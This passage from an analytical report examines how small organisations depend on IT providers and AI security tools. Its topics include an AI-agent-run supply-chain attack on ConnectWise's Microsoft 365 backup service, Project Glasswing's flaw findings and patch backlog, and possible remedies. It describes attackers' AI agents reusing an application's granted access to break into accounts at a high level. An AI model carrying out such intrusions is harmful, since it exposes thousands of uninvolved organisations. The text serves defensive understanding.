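Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, a free set of AI agents for testing security that can run on any language model. It first tried to guess passwords, making more than 151,000 failed attempts on 327 user accounts at eight organisations in four days without getting in (Kapko, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, 2026).

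The next day the group turned to ConnectWise. The group's agents used the backup application's login details to try to enter the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. These organisations had already given the application access and no employee had to log in, so the hardware keys that the practice bought for its nine staff would not have stopped the agents.

Microsoft did not say how many organisations the agents got into. Huntress saw attempts against more than 1,000, and more than 300 appeared to succeed. But one of its analysts told Burke that some of those organisations didn't have the application, so a successful login didn't always give access to anything. In some accounts, the agents then added their own login details and changed who had administrator powers. Such changes can let an intruder back in after ConnectWise has repaired its service.

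People were still involved. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes its data as showing an operator steering scripted tools, and considers this consistent with Microsoft's account of an AI agent. Storm-0940 is also mainly interested in governments, defence companies and similar targets, so it probably had no use for a dentist's emails. But its agents could try thousands of organisations so easily that it had little need to leave out the less useful ones.

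ConnectWise switched the service off on 17 October, and more than 2,300 IT companies lost it. ConnectWise couldn't see into the customers' Microsoft accounts, so each IT company had to check its own customers. One IT company in New York took several hours to establish that none of its customers was affected, as Burke reports in *MSPs Scramble to Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (2026).

The service returned on 28 October, after a delay of a couple of days while Microsoft registered the new version. IT companies then had to grant it access again for each customer, which took five to ten minutes each time, according to Burke's *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (2026). At that rate, an IT company with 100 customers would have needed 8 to 17 hours. A practice that relied on the service had no new backups for 11 days, and restarting them depended on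 its IT company, ConnectWise and Microsoft.

Ordinary criminals use the same route. In August 2026, a ransomware gang began attacks that Microsoft thinks relied on a flaw in N-central, another remote-management program. The maker, N-able, released an emergency fix on 2 August and another on 6 August because the first wasn't enough. The Record reports that Huntress later found more than half of the cloud-hosted N-central servers it could reach among its partners still unpatched. Customers were exposed because their IT companies hadn't patched. Turning N-central off would have removed the danger, but the IT companies would have lost their means of patching customers' computers.

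In November, ConnectWise disabled five add-ons to its remote-support program at about 400 IT companies after researchers linked one of the add-ons to malware on 288 computers, according to *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say* (Otto, 2026). *Why Managed Service Providers Are Now Ground Zero for Attacks* (Sivesind, 2026) summarises a report in which ConnectWise warns that one breach at an IT company can expose dozens or hundreds of small businesses.

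### How common such attacks are

Verizon found third-party involvement in 55% of breaches at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, compared with 48% of all breaches. The overall figure was 30% a year earlier. It would be easy to conclude that most small victims are now attacked through their IT company, but Verizon's definition is much broader than that. It covers three situations:

- An attacker uses a flaw in a product that the victim bought, or a back door that someone hid in it.
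- An attacker steals the victim's data from a company that stores it.
- An attacker breaks into a supplier and uses its connection or login details to reach the victim.

The first situation would apply if an intruder got in through a flaw in the practice's router, even if the practice had never hired an IT company. Intruders got in through software flaws in 26% of small organisations' breaches, so these flaws could account for almost half of the 55%. Doing without an IT company would not prevent those breaches, and might cause more of them if nobody else installed the patches.

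The number of attacks through IT companies is harder to find. *Major Ransomware Groups Among Biggest Attackers Of MSP Customers* (Alspach, 2026) reports a talk to IT company executives by Justin Bradley, a manager at CrowdStrike. Bradley said that the gang behind the Akira ransomware had increased its attacks by 134% in a year and was the biggest attacker of IT companies' customers. But he had been alerted to only a little more than ten of its attacks involving IT companies. That number is small even though CrowdStrike sells to these companies and so has a reason to emphasise the threat. However, one such attack can have hundreds of victims.

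Suppose, using invented numbers, that a practice handling its own security has a 3% yearly chance of losing £20,000, for an average loss of £600 a year. Hiring an IT company cuts that chance to 1% but adds a 0.5% chance of an attack through the IT company, which would cost the practice £40,000 because all the company's customers would need help at once. The average loss is now £200 + £200 = £400, so delegating lowers it by £200 a year. If cheap AI agents multiply all these chances by five, delegating lowers it by £1,000. Delegation can therefore be worth more as attacks increase, even though attacks on providers increase too. The result would reverse if agents made providers much more attractive to attack than their customers.

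### Depending on a provider

A practice manager would struggle to tell whether an IT company is any good. With a 3% chance of an attack each year, 74% of practices would get through ten years unharmed with no protection, so a useless provider could show a long list of satisfied customers. Customers can compare prices more easily than quality, so a careful company that charges more may lose business to a careless one.

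Customers often can't see their providers' failings. Raissipour told Kovar that a few of ConnectWise's test accounts had lacked two-factor authentication. No dentist could have known this, whether or not it helped the intruders. Other suppliers have similar weaknesses. In data Verizon obtained on suppliers' cloud systems, it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions, and only 23% of suppliers had fully corrected missing or badly configured two-factor authentication.

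Contracts usually give customers little compensation when a provider fails. Delta Air Lines put its losses from the CrowdStrike failure at about $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability at less than $10 million. Delta sued, which a dental practice could hardly afford to do. If a monitoring contract limits claims to one year's fees, a practice paying $1,800 a year can recover no more than $1,800.

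Leaving a provider can also be difficult. The IT company may be the only one with the administrator passwords, the network settings and the backups, and its software may be on every machine. A customer in this position has to accept a price rise or pay somebody to rebuild the system. Customers may also end up with a supplier they never chose, as happened to users of Cloud Backup when ConnectWise bought its owner, SkyKick, in 2024.

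The family has a similar problem with platforms. If Google or Apple locks the account that holds their email, photos and passkeys, they could lose access to most of their other accounts the same day, and they would have no contract manager to call.

#### When access to an AI model ends

Monitoring companies increasingly use AI models that belong to someone else, and those models can also become unavailable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users abroad regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

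Businesses lost access without warning, and most had no right to compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that ordinary plans for supplier failure didn't cover this because the supplier hadn't failed and couldn't fix the problem. They add that the danger is mostly in the future, since most successful break-ins still exploit basic mistakes.

The paper is about what countries without a leading AI company can do, and its proposals include negotiating guaranteed access, sharing computing power with neighbours and keeping open models in reserve. A dental practice has no bargaining power of this kind. But Woodward and Rogoyski compare countries cut off from the best models to Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organisations. Like those countries, a practice whose monitoring service depends on one model could lose part of its protection because of a US government decision.

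A monitoring company could keep a downloaded model as a spare, since nobody can switch it off remotely, but it would probably be weaker than the company's usual model. In British and American government tests published in July 2026, the open Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. These tests measured attacking, so the gap in defence may be different. Criminals can download the same model and would still have it if a government restricted other models, so a sudden withdrawal could deprive law-abiding defenders of their tools while leaving some attackers as capable as before.

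### Whether this counts as defending oneself

People rarely protect themselves without help. They buy locks and call the fire brigade, and nobody thinks them defenceless because they can't make a lock or drive a fire engine. On this view, a practice that hires a good monitoring service is defending itself in the normal way, and the skill it needs is choosing and paying a specialist. The 2023 US cybersecurity strategy reflected a similar view.

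The opposing view is that these comparisons ignore how much access an IT company has. It can change anything on its customers' computers all year, whereas a locksmith doesn't normally keep a key to every house in town and firefighters leave when the fire is out. The practice has less to fear from ordinary intruders, but it now has to trust people it can't supervise, and their suppliers, whose names it may not know. The Kaseya and CrowdStrike failures also spread within hours, whereas a fault at a lock factory doesn't open every door at once.

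If the standard is being no worse off, it doesn't matter who does the work, so the first view is right about most of what a small target needs. The practice wouldn't have watched its own network at night anyway, and refusing help would leave it with more control over a system it can't protect. But the objection about access is also right, and is a good reason to limit what the provider can do and to prepare for its failure. A practice that could keep running through a week of problems at its IT company, or replace the company within a month, still has some control over its own defence.

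### What a small customer can check

The practice manager can start by asking for a list of every outside company and application with access to the practice's systems, and what each may change. Microsoft 365 administrators can see which applications have access. The manager can remove any that nobody uses and ask whether a backup service needs permission to change accounts. The manager can also ask whether the provider uses two-factor authentication on every account, including test accounts, and who may disconnect a computer overnight without calling first.

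At least one backup should be out of the provider's reach. ProPublica describes an attack in which ransomware encrypted the computers and backups of an IT company's clients, and paying was the only way to restore the files. The practice's unplugged drives would survive such an attack, as long as the IT company doesn't keep them plugged into its own equipment. They would also have been available during the 11 days when ConnectWise's service was off.

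To be able to leave, the practice needs its own administrator account, with the login details in a safe. It should own its web address and be able to export its records in a form another company can use. The manager should read the notice period and liability limit before signing, while the provider still wants the business. On the last day of the contract, someone other than the old provider should remove the provider's programs and permissions and change the passwords it knew, because an intruder could use forgotten access.

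## Who gets protected and who does not

A practice manager has to know enough to ask an IT company for a list of everyone with access to the practice's systems, and to understand the answer. Many households and organisations don't know enough to do either. Others know what they should do but can't pay for it, or depend on a supplier that won't help.

### Why some targets have less protection

Devices lose protection when their makers stop writing updates, and people with little money often keep devices longer or buy them second-hand. In an invented example, a new phone costs £490 and will get updates for seven years, while a used one costs £120 and has one year left. The new phone costs £70 per year of updates and the used one £120. Someone who has only £120 therefore pays more for each protected year, or keeps using the phone after the updates stop. The dental practice has a more expensive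 version of this problem, since replacing its old Windows computer could mean replacing the X-ray machine too.

An organisation is below the security poverty line if it has too little money, skill and influence to protect itself adequately. Wendy Nather, the security researcher who coined the term, explains in *The Security Poverty Line, and junk food* (2011) how a shortage of money leads to other problems. A poor organisation has no IT staff, or one person who is too busy fixing faults to look after the systems that still work. It runs everything on old hardware until that breaks, buys the cheapest software, and leaves back doors open for whoever it can persuade to help. After a few years nobody can change one part without breaking another. Untangling such a system can double the cost of moving to a new one, so the organisation tends to stay below the line.

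In Nather's rough survey, $2,000 bought mostly the oldest tools, such as firewalls, antivirus programs and scanners that list problems the owner can't afford to fix. It was not enough for monitoring. Prices have since fallen, and at the price assumed in the previous section, $2,000 would now pay for a year's monitoring of the practice's computers. Free software is of limited help because somebody has to install and maintain it, and Nather asks who at a dentist's office would know how.

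Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organisations are a slightly different group, since they include firms that could afford to patch everything and don't.

Language models can write fluent scams in dozens of languages, but protection has reached those languages more slowly. Google launched its scam detection for text messages in English first, so a family that speaks Polish at home could have received convincing Polish scams before it got any warnings about them.

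Age can make ordinary security advice harder to follow. Das Chowdhury's *Ought should not assume can* describes a survey that asked sixty older people what might stop someone their age from acting on such advice. The aim was to list the basic abilities a person needs before the advice is useful, so that researchers could measure "security and privacy poverty". The survey collected barriers that people could imagine but didn't test how often those barriers stop anyone. It also doesn't show that older people are easier to fool, and few of the volunteers in the Californian phishing experiment were fooled.

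Poorer households may suffer fewer attacks than richer ones, since they own fewer devices and have less money to steal. But the same loss hurts them more, because for some of them a £250 fraud takes several weeks' food money.

Small customers have little influence over their suppliers. A hospital group can refuse to buy an X-ray machine unless the maker promises ten years of updates. A small practice that has already bought the machine can no longer do that, and it is only one of perhaps thousands of customers.

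### The gap between small and large organisations

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 804 leaders in 92 countries, according to Scoop's *New Report*. Organisations with small revenues were twice as likely as those with large revenues to rate their cyber resilience, or ability to withstand and recover from attacks, as insufficient. Among small organisations, 46% named a shortage of security skills as one of their greatest obstacles, compared with 29% of large ones.

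The differences between sectors were larger. Among non-governmental organisations, 37% reported insufficient resilience, compared with 23% of public bodies and 11% of private companies. A parish charity is therefore probably less resilient than a dental practice. Lack of funds was named as an obstacle by 63% of chief executives at insufficiently resilient organisations, compared with 15% at highly resilient ones.

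The survey collected leaders' opinions of their own organisations and did not test their security. A dentist who has never noticed an intruder might give the practice a high rating. Few nine-person practices are likely to have taken part. Of the organisations with insufficient resilience, 85% said they lacked critical skills and people, but the survey can't establish that this shortage caused the poor resilience. A leader who has just rated the organisation poorly may be looking for an explanation.

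AI could widen the gap in protection before narrowing it. The World Economic Forum found that larger companies use more AI security tools, and 54% of all respondents said limited knowledge and skills were an obstacle to adopting them. Even when a tool is nearly free, someone has to be able to tell whether it is working.

### Early access to the strongest models

Access to the strongest AI has been deliberately unequal. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The company kept the model from the public because it had no safeguards reliable enough to stop attackers misusing it. In June, it added about 150 more organisations to the project. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic.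 For most partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That seems a sensible way to ration a scarce and dangerous tool, since fixing a flaw in Windows protects far more people than fixing one in a dentist's network. But it gives little help to users of obscure software, such as the dental practice's imaging program. AI has made such programs more worthwhile to attack, and a scheme that favours widely used software is unlikely to include their makers.

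Access has since widened. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals vetted by Anthropic. In a test of 50 tasks, the model's safeguards blocked all 50 for users without approval, 46 at the most restricted level and none at the next. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, the practice's IT company could apply for the most restricted level with an ordinary team subscription. Anyone can already use the public models to review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts.

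Lack of access to the best models may matter less to the practice than it seems. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI-run attacks have not so far created a way into well-maintained systems. If that remains true, neglecting its X-ray computer harms the practice more than having no access to Mythos. The practice does still depend on what the organisations with access manage to repair.

### How many flaws have been fixed

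The Hacker News reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Outsiders can't check most of that total. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repair their own software, the repairs don't appear in Anthropic's public records. The family's laptops may have received hundreds of these repairs overnight.

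The public records cover open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, look after each program. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, who went through Anthropic's public ledger as it stood on 2 November:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
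| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate of another finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Maintainers have yet to fix the great majority of these flaws. About 4% of the 5,083 in the first two rows are marked fixed, while Anthropic's own dashboard for the same date lists 629 of 5,087 reported flaws as patched, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026). It is unclear why the two counts differ so much.

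Some delay is expected, because more than 4,600 of the ledger's entries had appeared since early September. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 15 more entries were marked fixed over those eight weeks, so older reports were moving slowly too. In June, Schneier had already found it odd that almost nothing had been patched, and criticised Anthropic for releasing so little detail (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026).

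Maintainers also have to work out which reports are worth acting on. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a program for transferring data that runs on a huge number of devices. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. He judged that 19 of those weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. This is only one project, and Anthropic says outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But checking false reports still leaves volunteers less time for repairs.

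Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally mean that maintainers repaired the other flaws before attackers knew about them.

### Who gains when shared software is repaired

The best argument for helping a few large organisations and maintainers first is that everyone else uses their software. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes two in dnsmasq, a small program that many home routers use to give devices their addresses and to look up websites. Once dnsmasq's maintainer has released a fix, every router maker can use it for free, and people who own the routers don't need to know about the program.

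The repair protects a household only if the router's maker puts it into an update and the router installs that update. Anthropic acknowledges that releasing a patch doesn't guarantee that it will be widely installed. The nine-year-old router won't get the repair, and its owners may be worse off once it is published, because attackers can learn from it.

Publishing a repair can shift risk onto the owners who don't install it. Suppose 100 routers share a flaw, and attackers have a 10% chance of discovering it by themselves within a year and breaking into all of them. The expected number of break-ins is 10. If somebody else finds the flaw first and publishes a repair, ninety routers install it, but attackers learn about the flaw from the repair and break into the other ten. The expected number is still 10, but the chance of a break-in has fallen from 10% to zero for ninety owners and risen to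 100% for the rest.

Attackers with good AI of their own might have a 50% chance of finding the flaw unaided. The expected number of break-ins would then be 50 without the repair and still 10 with it. The case for searching and repairing therefore gets stronger as attackers improve, which is a good reason to continue with projects like Glasswing. But the repair doesn't help the ten owners whose routers never get the update. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) accepts that the limit on progress is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them, and the company says it will shift its support to that work. Getting patches into old devices is harder still, because often nobody is responsible for it.

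### When one household's weakness harms others

The owner of a hijacked router often doesn't notice, because the router keeps working. Other people suffer the damage. In 2016, criminals used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers, to flood an American internet company with traffic, and millions of people lost access to sites such as Twitter and Netflix.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Let *b* be what a household saves by protecting a device, *e* what other people save, and *C* the cost. The household has a financial reason to pay if *b* > *C*, but the protection is worth having if

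*b* + *e* > *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new router costs £80 and prevents £100 in expected losses, £30 for the family that buys it and £70 for other people. The router is worth buying overall, but a family that considers only its own losses won't buy it. Across millions of households, the result is too little protection, even if every family has calculated correctly.

Securing routers benefits outsiders only when a large share of owners do it together, because removing one router from a network of two million hijacked devices, like Kimwolf, makes almost no difference to the next attack. A family choosing a router in a shop can't coordinate all those owners, but a maker can send one update to every device it has sold. Even if an update for a million routers cost £500,000, that would be 50p per router, compared with £80 for a new one.

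Cheap AI agents weaken one argument for leaving people to buy their own protection. When attackers had limited time, a household that protected itself partly diverted them to its neighbours. An attacker with many agents can try every household anyway, so one household's precautions do less harm to the others, and subsidising those precautions becomes a better use of public money.

### Who could pay instead

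Several remedies move the cost or the work away from small targets, though none reaches everybody:

| Remedy | Who pays | Does it reach the family? | Does it reach the practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK product rules | Makers, then buyers through prices | Yes, for new devices | For new office devices, but not the X-ray machine |
| Filtering by internet providers | Providers, then subscribers | Yes, if it is on by default | Usually, on the same condition |
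| Free government services | Taxpayers | Mostly as advice | Yes, if it signs up |
| Volunteer help | Volunteers, universities and donors | Rarely | Sometimes, though charities often come first |
| Insurance | Policyholders | If they buy it | If it can afford the premium and meet the conditions |
| Subsidised AI tools | AI companies | Not directly | Not directly |

#### Duties on makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for nearly all products with software that can connect to other devices. It became law in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. As of December 2026, makers' main duty is to report serious security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Since 11 September, they have had 24 hours to send the authorities a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller one.

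Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to assess the risks of each product, sell it without known exploitable flaws, and supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The family will benefit when it buys its next router, probably even if it lives in Britain, because makers have little reason to write separate software for British customers. The Act won't require anyone to write updates for the nine-year-old router, and it won't help with the X-ray machine because it excludes medical devices, which have their own EU rules.

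Mayoral-Vilches argued in July 2026 that AI agents had already undermined the Act. He identifies four assumptions behind it:

- Finding flaws takes slow, skilled human work.
- A maker can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale.
- Exploitation is rare enough to notice and report.
- Repairs keep up with discoveries.

In his view the Act can cope with the failure of the first assumption, because it lets makers deal with the most dangerous flaws first, but not with the failure of the others. A camera could pass every check in December and, without being modified, be easy to break into by January because a new agent had found a flaw in it. The Act requires a new assessment when the maker substantially modifies the product, but not when attackers get better.

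As evidence that repairs can't keep up, he cites data in which the median time between a flaw's publication and an exploit for it fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. VulnCheck's median for 2025, given earlier, was 120 days. The two figures come from different collections of flaws and may define an exploit differently, so the exact number is doubtful, but the time is shrinking in both sets of data.

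He proposes that an AI agent, of the kind his company makes, keep testing and defending each product after its sale. He accepts that requiring such agents would cost money, which buyers of cheap devices might have to pay. His criticism of the one-off assessment seems right, but the Act also requires makers to keep repairing products after sale. Even slow repairs are an improvement for a household whose router gets none.

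British rules require less but are already in force. Since April 2024, makers of connected consumer products have had to avoid default passwords that are shared or easy to guess, tell people how to report a security problem, and state how long the product will get updates. The password rule blocks a common way of hijacking devices, and owners don't have to do anything to benefit. The law sets no minimum period for updates, so a maker can sell a cheap doorbell with one year of updates as long as it says so. The update rule therefore only helps people who look for the date and understand it.

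#### Filtering and public services

An internet provider can refuse to connect its customers to addresses that criminals are known to use. This suits people with little skill or time, because it can protect every device in the house. It works less well against an attacker who keeps renting new addresses. Some filters work only through the provider's own lookup service, so they would not have protected the households whose routers Russian intruders had switched to a different service.

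A provider can also notice when a customer's camera is flooding a website with traffic, and warn the customer or block the camera. But like the family, it has only a weak incentive to act, because it would have to pay for the staff and take the angry phone calls, while most of the benefit would go to the website's owner.

Britain's proposed "Cyber Shield" could protect both the family and the practice if it blocks attacks for everyone by default. If organisations have to join, it will probably attract the ones that already take security seriously, as Cyber Essentials did.

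The same problem limits existing services. Through its free Early Warning service, the NCSC tells British organisations when it learns of a possible break-in or weakness on their network. The practice could sign up in a few minutes, but it would first have to hear of the service, and it would need someone who could act on the warning.

Volunteers can supply some of that skill. In 2011, Nather called for hands-on help, perhaps as a community service, to fit advice to what poorer organisations can afford. The World Economic Forum describes a scheme called CyberPeace Builders, which matches skilled volunteers with non-governmental organisations. It presents the scheme as proof that targeted help improves security, but gives no figures comparing those organisations with similar ones that got no help. Students at some US universities run cybersecurity clinics for charities, local governments and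 small businesses.

Finding enough volunteers is difficult. Helping 1% of five million British organisations each year would take 5,000 volunteers if each could help ten. Volunteers also leave, and a charity whose volunteer set up its backups may find a year later that nobody knows how to restore them.

#### Insurance and subsidised AI

Insurance protects the practice from a sudden large loss but not from the cost of a lasting rise in attacks, because the premium rises with the risk. If cheap agents made attacks on the practice five times as likely, an insurer would need to charge about five times the premium to cover its claims.

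Insurers push some organisations to improve their security by requiring basic precautions, but those below the security poverty line may get neither the protection nor the insurance. One attack that hits thousands of customers at once, as the Kaseya attack nearly did, is harder for an insurer to cover than thousands of unrelated burglaries.

AI companies have begun to subsidise some defenders. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that Anthropic has committed up to $15 million in credits for its models to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments* reports that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each and use the credits to find and repair flaws.

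At $100,000 each, the money would cover 150 governments. The United States has roughly 90,000 local governments, and an equal share for each would be about $167. The credits also don't pay for staff to use them, and small governments are short of staff as well as money. The family and the practice can't apply, though they would benefit if the town that holds their tax records used its credits to find a flaw before an attacker did.
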